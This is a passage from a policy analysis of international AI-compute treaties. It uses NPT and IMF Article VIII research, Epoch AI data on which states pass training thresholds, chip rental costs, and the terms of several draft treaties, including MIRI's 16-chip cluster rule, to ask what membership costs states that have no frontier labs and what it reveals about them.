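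Lupu later worked with Matthew Fuhrmann on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which all but five members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. This case is closer to AI because the treaty limits a dangerous technology that most members were not developing. Earlier research had been inconclusive. Of 13 statistical studies, six found that the treaty was associated with less proliferation and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship, according to *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, from the Washington research institute CSIS. Fuhrmann and Lupu's *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016) paired observations of one country in one year, so that the member and non-member in each pair had similar estimated probabilities of ratifying and were alike in other measured respects. The estimated probability that a country would pursue nuclear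 weapons in a given year was 6.65% for non-members and 1.14% for members.

If those annual figures held for ten years, with each year independent of the last, about half of the non-members would pursue a weapon at some point, compared with 11% of the members. CSIS calls this the most credible statistical answer so far, and reports that unmeasured factors would have to be quite strong to reverse the finding. But it is not convinced that the treaty caused such a large difference. A government that wants a bomb has a strong reason to hide it, so the data are weakest on the motive that the matching has to capture. Researchers also often do not know when a weapons programme began or ended, and so few countries have built a bomb that reclassifying a handful of cases can change the result.

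CSIS illustrates the difficulty with three hypothetical members. One country never wanted nuclear weapons and joins gladly, to get help with civilian nuclear technology and the approval of others. A second did want them but joins under pressure from its allies, and inspections and the threat of sanctions then keep it from building any. In a third, one government joins sincerely and a later one regrets it but cannot expel the inspectors without revealing its plans. All three appear in the data as members without a bomb, and the second and third would prefer to be taken for the first.

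The third country incurred an option cost when it joined, whether or not it knew. *Why States Join Multilateral Nuclear Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Treaties*, a review of the research, argues that every state incurs a similar cost when it legally renounces nuclear weapons, because no government can predict its long-term security. This argument applies only partly to AI, because although any state might one day face a hostile neighbour, it is much less clear that any state might host one of the world's largest training runs.

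### Results across many fields

For *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022), Steven Hoffman and colleagues gathered 224 studies and combined the results of the 82 with better designs. Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects, but treaties on human rights, the environment, security and other subjects mostly did not. In those other fields, an enforcement mechanism was the only design feature that seemed able to make treaties more effective, which agrees with Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's argument that deep treaties need one.

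Article VIII therefore belongs to one of the two fields where treaties have worked best, and an estimate based on it may be too optimistic for an AI treaty. Investors could take their business elsewhere if a government rationed foreign currency, but they might well reward a government that quietly allowed a profitable training run.

A treaty can restrain some parties even if its average effect across all of them is small, because the average depends on whose behaviour it includes. Even using von Stein's model, Simmons and Hopkins found that, for countries with recent restrictions, the effect of Article VIII was about 10 points for the average non-signatory and 14 for the average signatory. The effect of a cap on training runs would differ far more between members.

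### Members that could not have broken the rule

Every country in the Article VIII data had foreign bills to pay and could have restricted the payments. Under a cap of 10^26 FLOP, most members of an AI treaty could not break the rule if they tried. Suppose again that 193 states join and only three are bound, and that the treaty leads each of those three to cut its largest training run by 40%, which brings it under the cap. The average cut across the membership is

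(3 × 40% + 190 × 0%) / 193 = 0.6%.

A researcher who averaged over all members would conclude that the treaty had done almost nothing, although it had reduced every training run it was meant to reduce. Even that small average effect would probably be undetectable. If each state's largest run typically varies by 20 percentage points from year to year for unrelated reasons, the average over 193 states will vary by about 1.4 points by chance, more than twice the effect.

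Compliance rates mislead in the opposite direction. If all three states that the cap would constrain join and then ignore it, 190 of the 193 members still comply, a rate of 98.4%. The table also shows the case where those three never join.

| What the three bound states do | Average cut among members | Members that comply | Effect on the runs above the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Join and cut by 40% | 0.6% | 100% | All three shrink |
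| Join and ignore the cap | 0% | 98.4% | None |
| Stay out and carry on | 0% | 100% | None |

The last row would produce the most misleading statistics. Every member stays below the cap and every non-member exceeds it, so a simple comparison would suggest that the treaty cut the probability of a forbidden run from 100% to zero, when it had not changed any state's plans. The whole difference is a screening effect, and none of the methods described above could correct for it. Matching would fail because the three outsiders have huge training runs and the 190 members have none, so no non-member resembles any member. A selection model would require a guess about how a state constrained by the cap behaves after joining, because no such state has joined.

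Weighting each state by its training compute would correct the dilution. If the three bound states account for 90% of the world's training compute, and each reduces its total by 40%, the weighted average cut is 36%. But that figure depends almost entirely on data from three countries, so adding 190 others to the dataset does not make it more reliable.

### Comparing bound states with one another

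To learn whether the cap constrains, a researcher needs to know what a bound member would have done outside the treaty. The closest available comparison is a non-member that the cap would bind if it joined, with similar companies, chips, money and ambitions. A state that the cap would not bind can't serve as this comparison, whether or not it joined.

With so few bound states, even a perfect result could easily be luck. If three of six bound states joined the treaty at random and membership had no effect, the three members would still make the three largest cuts to their training runs one time in 20. With only three bound states, two of them members, the equivalent result would occur by chance one time in three. If all three joined, there would be no outsiders to compare them with. Even with 42 to 47 pairs, the study by Simmons and Hopkins had an interval 39 points wide.

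Waiting for more years of data would help less than the number of observations suggests. Ten years of records on three countries make 30 observations, but these are not 30 separate tests, because a government that keeps to the cap in one year will usually do so in the next for the same reasons. The three countries might also influence one another, as countries in the same region did with Article VIII. If one government limits its training runs because another has, a comparison between them will understate what the treaty achieved.

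CSIS recommends detailed histories of individual countries when statistics fail. For an AI treaty, a historian would look for chip orders, power contracts and budgets that committed a company to a particular training run, and then for the reasons the run did not happen. The documents would have to date from before the negotiations, because a government might drop a plan early so that it could sign. Secrecy would be an obstacle, as it is with nuclear programmes.

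Researchers would have to rely less on such histories if the cap were lower, because it would constrain more states. With thirty states that the cap would constrain instead of three, some inside the treaty and some outside, researchers could at least match members with similar non-members.

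## Measurements: how many states each threshold would reach

A cap that constrained thirty states would have to be lower than every legal threshold described so far. The lowest of those is the European Commission's 10^23 FLOP, which a developer can reach for a few hundred thousand dollars. Even so, Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country* (2025), as updated in August 2026, lists models above that threshold from developers in only 19 of the 193 United Nations members, if Hong Kong counts as part of China.

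That list uses data from Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute with a database of more than 3,600 AI models. If a developer publishes enough detail, Epoch calculates training compute from the size of the model and its data, or from the number of chips and the length of the training run. Otherwise it may infer the compute from the model's scores on standard tests.

The counts below assign each model to the country where its developer is based, and treat a state as bound if one of its developers has already trained a model above the threshold. Past runs are an imperfect guide to future ones, because a company that passed 10^25 FLOP two years ago may not plan to do so again, while a company that has never come close may be preparing its first run of that size.

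### Developers above each threshold

In the public data, the United States is the only state with training runs above 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 3 used 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 used 3.8 × 10^26, and Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, used 5 × 10^26. Grok 4 is still the largest training run that Epoch AI knows of. The example of the imaginary agency had three governments above this threshold, two more than the public data show. A cap of 10^27 FLOP would not have stopped any publicly known run.

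In mid-2025, Epoch AI listed 33 models above the 10^25 FLOP threshold. American developers trained 26 of them and Chinese developers trained four. The French company Mistral trained two, Mistral Large and Mistral Large 2, and the Saudi oil company Aramco trained one, Metabrain. The threshold would therefore reach developers in four states. Epoch thinks another 22 models are below the threshold but cannot confidently rule them out.

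For 10^24 FLOP, a minimum and a maximum can be worked out. South Korea belongs in the count because of A.X K1, which SK Telecom (2025) announced in December 2025. This model has 519 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, but it uses only 33 billion of them to process each token, or short piece of text. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, and SK Telecom used roughly 10 trillion tokens, so the total is

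6 × (33 × 10^9) × 10^13 ≈ 2 × 10^24 FLOP.

The same formula gives about 3.8 × 10^24 for Falcon 180B, a model with 180 billion parameters that a government-backed institute in Abu Dhabi trained on 3.5 trillion tokens in 2023. So at least six states have passed 10^24. At most 19 have, because only 19 have a model above 10^23.

| Threshold | States with a developer estimated to be above it | Other states that may be above it | Rent for one run at the threshold |
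|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 1: United States | China; UK, through Google DeepMind | $139 million |
| 10^25 FLOP | 4: United States, China, France, Saudi Arabia | UK, through Google DeepMind | $14 million |
| 10^24 FLOP | At least 6: the same four, South Korea, United Arab Emirates | Up to 13: Australia, Bulgaria, Canada, Finland, Germany, Israel, Japan, Poland, Russia, Singapore, Switzerland, Ukraine, UK | $1.4 million |

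Even among these states, the distribution is very uneven. By September 2025, Epoch AI had counted 320 models above 10^23 FLOP from the United States and 169 from China, compared with 45 from the European Union and 42 from the United Kingdom. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) uses Epoch's narrower set of notable models and counts 50 from the United States in 2025, 30 from China, five from South Korea and one each from France, Canada, the United Kingdom and Hong Kong. The gap is wider when measured by compute. Poleg, who charts Epoch's data, finds that the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated training compute.

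### Missing and doubtful estimates

Epoch labels its estimates by margin of error. A "confident" figure should be accurate within a factor of 3, a "likely" one within a factor of 10, and a "speculative" one within a factor of 30. These margins are wide for a rule with a sharp threshold. Epoch's figure for GPT-4.5 is 6.4 × 10^25 in one table, which is below a 10^26 cap, and 3.8 × 10^26 in another, which is well above it.

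The evidence for including France and Saudi Arabia in the table is similarly weak. Epoch labels its figure of 2.1 × 10^25 for Mistral Large 2 "likely", so the true number could be below 10^25. The estimate for Aramco's model is 1.1 × 10^25, and an error of a tenth could remove Saudi Arabia from the count. The Chinese company DeepSeek released V4-Pro in April 2026, and Epoch puts it at 9.7 × 10^24, just under the European threshold, but that estimate is also only accurate to within a factor of 10.

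There are often no figures for the newest closed models. Epoch's table leaves the training compute blank for Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, among others. Stanford HAI reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size of several of their largest models, how much data they used or how long training took.

These American gaps hardly affect the count of states, because the United States is already above every threshold in the table. A single missing figure from another country could change it. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max has a speculative estimate of 1.5 × 10^25, but the true figure could be as high as 4.5 × 10^26, and its successor Qwen3.7-Max has no estimate. China may therefore have passed 10^26 already. France may also have passed 10^25, since Epoch has no figure for Mistral Medium 3.

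The United Kingdom is uncertain for a different reason, a legal one that better measurement would not resolve. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but Epoch's table assigns its models to the United States, where its parent company is based. Epoch estimates that DeepMind's Gemini 1.0 Ultra took 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train. If a treaty placed the duty on the state where a laboratory has its headquarters, the United Kingdom would be the fifth state above 10^25, and possibly the second or third above 10^26. If the duty fell on the parent company's state instead, the United Kingdom might not count at either threshold.

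### Headquarters, data centres, chips and customers

Suppose a company in Paris rents chips that Amazon owns in a Swedish data centre, trains a model using more than 10^25 FLOP and sells it in Brazil. Depending on its wording, a treaty could make France, Sweden, the United States or Brazil responsible for the training run. All the counts so far would have assigned it to France.

If the duty falls on the state that hosts the data centre, a treaty could reach several times as many governments. *AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) found that the large public cloud companies offered AI chips in a little over thirty countries, though many of those sites may be too small for a large training run. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz and colleagues, 2025) found that about 75% of the computing power in its dataset was in the United States and 15% in China, leaving about 10%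 for all other countries. The dataset covered only 10 to 20% of the world's capacity, so these shares are approximate.

One very large site can also change a host country's position. Amazon's data centre for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has the computing power of roughly 700,000 Nvidia H100 chips, according to Epoch AI, and cost about $35 billion. If the whole site worked on one model, it could pass 10^26 FLOP in about four days. A site a twentieth as large could do so in under three months, so a country with no AI developers could host such a run if it attracted a site of that size.

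Five US companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, together owned about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. If a treaty made the chip owner's government responsible for training runs, the US government would be responsible for most of the world's large ones, wherever they took place. The Swedish government would then have no duties regarding the training run on its own territory.

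If a state's duties depend on whether a model has customers there, nearly every state has some duty. The European Union and New York both regulate on this basis. According to Epoch's data, only five of the EU's 27 members (Bulgaria, Finland, France, Germany and Poland) have a developer with a model above 10^23 FLOP, and only France has one above 10^25. A treaty that required each member to keep unlicensed models off its market would give all 193 states a task. The task might be small, since a government could copy another country's list of licensed models, but claim (a), that the terms cost most states nothing, would no longer be strictly true.

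### The price of crossing a threshold

The headquarters count leaves 189 states with no known model above 10^25 FLOP. Many of them could afford to train one. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second at its peak, and a well-run training job gets about 4 × 10^14 useful ones out of it. In an hour, that comes to

4 × 10^14 × 3,600 ≈ 1.4 × 10^18 operations.

A run of 10^25 FLOP therefore takes about 7 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, the rent is about $14 million, and a run of 10^26 FLOP costs ten times as much. Rental rates vary with the provider and the length of the contract, but even at $4 per chip-hour, a 10^25 run would cost about $28 million.

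This calculation seems about right when compared with a developer's reported cost. Epoch AI inferred from test scores that training Claude 3.5 Sonnet took about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which would cost $50 million at $2 an hour. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that the model cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train.

Besides renting compute for the final run, a new developer has to pay engineers, collect data, run experiments and cover the cost of failed attempts. If all of this tripled the cost, a model at 10^25 FLOP would cost about $42 million, less than many modern fighter aircraft. The smallest island states could not afford that, but most governments could if they wanted to. At 10^26 FLOP, the tripled cost is over $400 million, which far fewer governments could justify.

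A run of 10^25 FLOP would also use only a small share of the world's AI chips. Spread over 90 days, it needs about 3,200 H100s. Stanford HAI puts the world's AI computing capacity at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, so the run would occupy roughly one chip in 5,300. A government would still have to find a provider willing to rent it the chips, and American export rules might prevent that. It would need people who have done this kind of work before, and they are scarce and expensive.

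So a threshold of 10^25 would leave many states unbound more because they choose not to train a model that large than because they can't. They have good reason not to, since anyone can download DeepSeek-V4-Pro for free and adapt it. A government that spent $42 million on a first model of its own would probably end up with something worse.

Some governments want their own model anyway. SK Telecom built A.X K1 for a South Korean government project on "sovereign" AI (models a country develops for itself) and presented it as a step towards making the country one of the world's top three AI powers. At $2 an hour, the computing for A.X K1 would have cost about $2.8 million. A run at the 10^25 threshold would cost $11 million more. On the evidence so far, a 10^25 cap would not constrain South Korea, but there is little reason to assume that this will hold for ten years. Its option cost is probably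 much higher than that of a country without such a programme.

### Forecasts to the end of 2028

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many publicly released models will have crossed each fixed threshold by the end of each year through 2028. They projected the total computing power used for AI, which they expected to grow about 4.1-fold a year, and assumed that 40% of it would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They then divided the training share among models of different sizes, following the pattern of 2017 to 2023. In 2023, for example, about 90% of training compute went to models within a factor of ten of the largest.

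| End of year | Models above 10^25 FLOP: median (90% interval) | Models above 10^26 FLOP: median (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

When Kumar and Manning ran the method on 2020 to 2023, the true counts always fell within its 90% intervals. This is a fairly easy test, because they had fitted the method to data from the same years.

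The record since then is too patchy to confirm or refute the forecast. Epoch's count of 33 models above 10^25 FLOP in mid-2025, with another 22 in doubt, was already just inside the interval for the end of that year. Epoch's estimates also put at least four models from 2025 above 10^26 (Grok 3, GPT-4.5, Grok 4 and, more speculatively, Claude Opus 4), which is inside the interval but near the bottom. The forecast for 2026 can't be checked this way, because the companies most likely to have crossed 10^26 no longer publish enough to show it. According to Epoch AI, the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If the compute used in the largest run had kept growing at that rate after Grok 4, it would have reached 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP by July 2026, but no outsider has identified a run of that size.

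Fewer models may cross the threshold than the forecast implies. Several of the strongest Chinese models have stayed under 10^25, including Kimi K2.5 (5.8 × 10^24), GLM-4.7 (4.4 × 10^24) and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Their developers have been getting better performance from training runs of this size.

Kumar and Manning count models, and a hundred new ones could all come from states that already have a model above the threshold, so any conversion into states is little better than a guess. Epoch's data include 33 models from four states above 10^25, and roughly 600 models from 19 states above 10^23. If the number of states rises with the number of models at the rate those two points imply, the 165 models forecast for the end of 2028 would come from nine or ten states, leaving over 180 states with none.

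### When smaller runs produce better models

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less training compute, through better data, model designs and training methods, which researchers call algorithmic progress. Epoch's capabilities index, which combines many tests into one score, gives 137.6 to GPT-4.5, released in February 2025. Six months later OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, which scored 140.6 with an estimated 4.9 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute, a little over 1% of Epoch's higher estimate for GPT-4.5. Even if both estimates were off by the most their labels allow, in the directions that narrow the gap, gpt-oss-120b would have used less than half as much compute as GPT-4.5.

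Regulators who choose a threshold to cover models with certain abilities would therefore have to keep lowering it. Suppose 10^26 FLOP is enough today to produce some dangerous ability, and the amount needed falls by two-thirds each year. The threshold would then have to fall to about 1.1 × 10^25 after two years and 1.2 × 10^24 after four. On present counts, the number of states above it would rise from one to about four and then to six or more. The true numbers would be higher, since more developers will have trained at those scales by then. The cost of renting chips for a training run at the threshold would also fall over the four years, from $139 million to less than $2 million, even if chips became no cheaper.

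The comparison with GPT-4.5 probably exaggerates how fast this would happen. The newer model is a reasoning model, which uses extra compute each time it answers, and training compute doesn't include that. Small models can also learn from the outputs of larger ones. If they can reach a given level of capability only by doing so, a cap on the largest training runs would slow the small models too, and regulators would have less reason to lower the cap.

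There is also pressure to raise the threshold. Epoch AI warns that regulators who rely on compute thresholds will have to either deal with a large number of models or raise the threshold over time. An agency with forty inspectors might welcome a higher threshold, and so would a state whose companies were about to reach the old one. The direction of change would depend on whether members cared more about what a model can do or about how many models the agency has to examine.

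Kumar and Manning also tested thresholds that move with the largest model. Their median forecast is that a rule covering every new model within a factor of ten of the largest so far would apply to a steady 14 to 16 models a year until 2028. They add that such a rule makes sense only if the danger comes partly from being near the frontier rather than from the absolute amount of compute. When Mistral released Large 2 in July 2024, the largest run on Epoch's list was Gemini 1.0 Ultra, at 5 × 10^25 FLOP. The threshold would have been 5 × 10^24, low enough to cover Large 2 and bind France. Since Grok 4, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25, so Mistral could now train another model the size of Large 2 without being covered. Every model that Epoch places above the new threshold has an American developer.

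## Draft treaties: what each asks of states without frontier labs

Treaty drafters have mostly chosen lower training-compute thresholds than legislators. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed proposals made since 2023 and found thresholds of 10^21, 10^23, 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, whereas California's law starts at 10^26. A single H100, rented at $2 an hour, could complete a run of 10^21 FLOP in about 29 days for about $1,400, so almost any state could afford to cross the lowest threshold.

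Some duties in the draft treaties begin only when a developer crosses a threshold, so a state with no such developer can ignore them. Others apply to every party from the first day, such as passing a law, registering chips, admitting inspectors or refusing to trade with states outside the treaty. Duties of this second kind largely determine whether joining would burden a state without frontier labs.

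The terms vary widely across five proposals. Scholefield and colleagues propose a Conditional AI Safety Treaty that would put large training runs under outside oversight. Robert Trager and colleagues proposed in 2023 that an international body certify states whose AI rules meet a common standard. That year, Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil drafted a worldwide cap on training compute. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) would let states import the most advanced chips only if they regulate frontier AI. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, go furthest. Their *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would halt progress towards AI that far exceeds human abilities, and they think the halt might have to last for decades.

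### Oversight, certificates and a cap

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty would require developers above the compute threshold to submit their models, information security and governance to audits. An international network of AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced models, would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. At 10^25 FLOP, the highest threshold in the review, this would affect developers in about four states. The other parties would have no developers to audit. They would still give up some control over future AI development, because most have no safety institute of their own. If one of their companies later passed the threshold, other countries' institutes might decide whether it could continue.

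Belfield's threshold is higher still, at 10^26 FLOP. He considers this the emerging standard and expects it to rise with the technology, so that regulators could concentrate on five to ten of the world's biggest companies. An international agency would set safeguards for the largest training runs and monitor compliance, but most member states would have no such runs. The training rules in either treaty would therefore require very little of most states. However, Belfield also attaches conditions to buying chips, which would affect many more states.

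Trager and colleagues' proposal sets a threshold of 10^24 FLOP, according to Scholefield and colleagues. At least six states have a developer above it. But the main duty falls on governments, whatever their companies do. Belfield explains that the proposed International AI Organization would certify whole jurisdictions instead of monitoring firms and facilities, following the model of the international bodies for aviation, shipping and money laundering. A state with no AI developer would still need adequate rules and a regulator to be certified. Without a certificate, certified states could refuse its goods if their supply chains involved AI, and could stop selling it specialised chips. A country that exports car parts from factories run with AI software might therefore pass an AI licensing law to protect those exports.

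Miotti and Wasil's cap, as worded, would place a heavy burden on nearly every state. Each party would have to prohibit AI systems above 10^24 FLOP and regulate those between 10^21 and 10^24. Both duties cover using a system as well as developing it, and the text makes no exception for existing systems. GPT-4 took 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, by Belfield's figures, so even a government with no AI industry would have to stop its citizens from using GPT-4 and anything larger. The lower threshold is half of Belfield's figure for GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. Any organisation that used a system above that threshold would have to show that it was following appropriate safeguards.

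Limiting these duties to training would remove nearly all of this cost for states without developers, without changing the thresholds. The other duties Miotti and Wasil propose for every party are lighter, and for a state with few chips they would be small fixed costs. Each government would prepare and test a plan for halting dangerous AI development quickly, report where its large concentrations of advanced chips are, protect whistleblowers, join an international hotline and attend a yearly conference in Geneva to review the cap.

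### Training limits in the MIRI draft

Scher and colleagues would let people keep using existing models, so their halt would be milder for an ordinary user than Miotti and Wasil's cap. It is much stricter about training, even on a small scale. Their draft also sets a separate limit on post-training (further training of a finished model), which includes any training of a model that existed before the treaty. The costs in the table assume $2 per chip-hour, as before.

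| Training compute | Rule in the MIRI draft | Approximate rent |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No report or permission needed | Up to $14,000 |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Advance report, approval and monitoring | $14,000 to $1.4 million |
| Post-training above 10^23 FLOP | Banned | Over $139,000 |
| Any run above 10^24 FLOP | Banned | Over $1.4 million |

The ban starts at slightly less training compute than was used for models near the state of the art in August 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues chose a low threshold because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, and because they wanted a margin in case developers found ways to get more out of the same amount of computing.

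A developer planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would have to disclose all its training code and data to the treaty's technical body. Inspectors representing the United States and China would have to be on site and approve the run in writing, and the developer could use only techniques on an approved list. A company in Lisbon spending $20,000 to adapt a foreign model would thus need permission from two foreign governments. California's law does not apply to such companies. The technical body could make exceptions for activities it considered safe, such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles, and the burden on countries without frontier labs would depend heavily on how readily it granted them.

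### Sixteen chips

The rule on chips would affect more states than the training limits would. It applies to what the draft calls a covered chip cluster, any set of AI chips, in one place or closely networked, with more computing capacity or memory than 16 H100s. That many H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Amazon's site for Anthropic in Indiana has roughly 44,000 times the capacity of 16 H100s.

The draft's limit is 15,824 trillion operations a second, exactly what two standard servers with eight H100s each can perform. Three such servers in the same building would count, and so would every supercomputer. A single server with eight of Nvidia's newer B200 chips would also count, because it can perform about 18,000 trillion operations a second at the precision the draft uses.

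Scher and colleagues set the limit at 16 H100s partly to fit their limits on training. By their fairly optimistic estimate, 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, so an unregistered cluster just under the limit would be a poor way to do a banned run. They also wanted to leave hobbyists alone, since very few individuals own that many chips. They would consider a limit of eight, but they expect small clusters to be hard to find. Data centres with 100,000 chips are easy to locate, and those with 10,000 probably are too, but Scher and colleagues are unsure about 1,000 and think clusters of fewer than 100 could be quite difficult to find.

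Unlike hobbyists, a research university, bank, oil company or national weather service could afford half a million dollars' worth of computers in many countries, including ones that have never produced a notable AI model. The large cloud companies alone offer AI chips in just over thirty countries, according to Hawkins and colleagues, and most of those sites probably have more than 16 chips. Being able to afford such a cluster doesn't prove that any particular state has one, and the smallest states may well have none. But even they would have to look for clusters before declaring that they had none.

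A state that did have clusters would have to find them all within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, move them into declared facilities and send the technical body a register of every chip, with its type, location and serial number where available. It would have to update the register at least every 90 days. Anyone who wanted to move an AI chip, even within the country, would need approval, and the government would have to give at least 14 days' notice. If a chip broke, its owner could not throw it away until officials had supervised its destruction and issued a certificate.

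The deadline looks unrealistic even by the drafters' estimates. In an appendix, they expect governments to register clusters of about 100 chips by day 100, but clusters of 16 only in the second year. A state with many small clusters would therefore probably be in breach of the treaty after four months, however hard it tried to comply.

Owners would keep their chips. Large data centres could stay where they are, under monitoring. A small cluster might have to move to a larger site, and its owner would use it remotely. Scher and colleagues don't consider this very onerous, because cloud customers already work this way. A hospital that keeps its computers on the premises to protect patients' records would still find the change unwelcome. Monitoring would be continuous and could involve inspectors, cameras and devices that allow the treaty's governing council to disable chips remotely. If the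 technical body could not be confident that a cluster was doing only permitted work, the owner would have to switch it off.

These costs add a term to the formula for what a member pays. A state with m covered clusters, each costing s a year to supervise, pays an additional ms a year. For example, 200 clusters at $100,000 each would add $20 million a year, even if nobody in the country had ever trained a model above 10^22 FLOP. Claim (a), that the terms cost most states nothing, is therefore nearly right for a training threshold of 10^26 FLOP and wrong for a chip threshold of 16. A treaty could contain both, and a government that looked only at the training threshold would badly underestimate what it was agreeing to.

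### Research that needs no large computer

A state with few chips might still have computer scientists, and the MIRI draft restricts what they may study. The restrictions cover research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, and research into training across many small sites that inspectors might miss. They also cover improvements to AI chips and chip manufacturing. The technical body would decide which of this research to ban and which to allow under monitoring. Parties could not fund, host, teach or publish banned research. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, climate modelling or medical diagnosis, would remain legal as long as it did not advance AI's general abilities.

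Scher and colleagues acknowledge that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but argue that their other limits would fail without it. If the computing needed for a given level of ability keeps falling by about two-thirds a year, inspectors will have to monitor ever smaller clusters, and eventually home computers. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing required by a factor of about seven, or roughly two years of ordinary progress.

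Every party would need a domestic agency to keep in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields, penalise those who broke the ban and receive reports of accidental discoveries. Governments would have to change their laws where necessary to allow the penalties. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, with the home government watching, and place auditors in organisations they considered high-risk.

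The number of people affected depends on how broadly the technical body interprets the restrictions. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, while the top AI conferences draw about 70,000 people. If the ban affected only the 5,000, it would matter mostly to states with large laboratories. If it also covered much of what the 70,000 work on, many states would have to stop research at their own universities. K in the cost formula, which counted only forgone training, would then have to include forgone research. For a country with a good computer science department and no AI company, that lost research could be the largest cost of joining.

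### Votes, fees and exit

In the MIRI draft, a state without frontier labs would have almost no say over these rules. It might join under a 16-chip limit and later be held to an eight-chip limit without having voted on the change. An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would appoint the head of the technical body and could veto its decisions. The Council could also amend the treaty for everyone by consensus. Other parties could recommend amendments, but the Council would not have to adopt them. If delay posed a security risk, the head of the technical body could immediately tighten the limits on training, chips and research, and the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it.

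A state that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, hand over or disable its covered clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. After it left, members could take what the draft calls protective actions against it if they had credible evidence that it was working towards superintelligence. These include cyber sabotage, seizure of chips and, as a last resort, military strikes on data centres. Members also promise not to treat one another's protective actions as provocations, provided the actions follow the treaty's rules.

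The terms for leaving increase the option cost. In the earlier example, a government with a 5% chance of attracting a $10 billion business had an expected loss of only $250 million, because it had an even chance of leaving the treaty in time. If leaving meant giving up the necessary chips, the government probably couldn't host the business inside or outside the treaty, so its expected loss would be close to 0.05 × $10 billion, or $500 million. Miotti and Wasil's draft requires only six months' notice and no surrender of chips, so joining it would have a lower option cost.

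Under the MIRI treaty, only Council members would pay for the regular budget, so other states would owe no fee. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is another version of the text, with the same limits on training and chips but different institutions. In this version, all parties would pay on a scale based on United Nations dues, and each would have a vote in a yearly conference. The conference would elect ten of the council's 15 members, and the five permanent members of the UN Security Council would hold the other seats.

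In this second version, most council decisions, including those on the training limits, need only a majority. States without laboratories could therefore elect council members who would tighten the limits over American and Chinese objections. These states would pay more than under the first version but have real influence over the two governments that matter most. That would probably make those two governments less willing to join.

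### Membership as the price of access

Some of the drafts would penalise states that stay out, though Miotti and Wasil's would not. At the other extreme, the MIRI draft would allow only parties to the treaty to have AI chips that could contribute to superintelligence. A treaty can't by itself bind a state that has not joined, so members would enforce this rule, normally by refusing to sell outsiders AI chips or the equipment to make them.

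The trade limits extend well beyond AI. Members would need the technical body's authorisation to sell outsiders any chip made with 28-nanometre technology or better, including the processors in ordinary phones and laptops. A country with no interest in AI might therefore join to protect its supply of phones. Outsiders could still rent AI chips in member states over the internet, under monitoring, but Scher and colleagues suggest that members could ban this too if necessary.

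Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement is more narrowly restrictive. Its members would not export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to a state unless the international agency had found that the state complied with the agency's safeguards. According to an estimate Belfield contributed to, these chips are less than 1% of all high-end chips and fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips. To qualify, a state would need approved rules for frontier AI and a system for tracking its advanced chips. Belfield doesn't define "large quantities" numerically, so it is unclear whether a university with 24 chips would need its government to qualify. If not, the agreement would burden most small states much less than the MIRI draft would.

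Belfield thinks the agreement could work with the active participation of just the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, because nearly all the crucial suppliers are there. Every other member would join mainly as a customer. Chips become outdated within a few years, so a state that stockpiled them and then left the agreement would not remain competitive for long.

An observer then has two possible explanations for each accession. Let A be the value of the access that a state would lose by staying out, R the value it puts on the restraint that its joining helps to bring about, and C its cost of membership. It joins if

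A + R > C.

Suppose access to chips (A) is worth $200 million a year to one country, and membership costs it $30 million a year. Its government thinks the halt is a mistake that does $50 million of harm a year, so the value it places on restraint (R) is −$50 million. It still joins, because 200 − 50 is greater than 30. A second country has the same membership cost but no use for the chips, so A is zero. Its government fears superintelligence and values the restraint at $40 million a year, so it joins too, because 40 is greater than 30. Both countries appear on the membership list, but only the second government supports the treaty's purpose.

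If the agency checks a country's laws before approving chip exports, certification is evidence that those laws exist. As with the IMF's Article VIII, joining reveals little about a government's intentions unless the entry test is hard to pass. Even a hard test would mostly show that the government was willing to regulate in return for chips.

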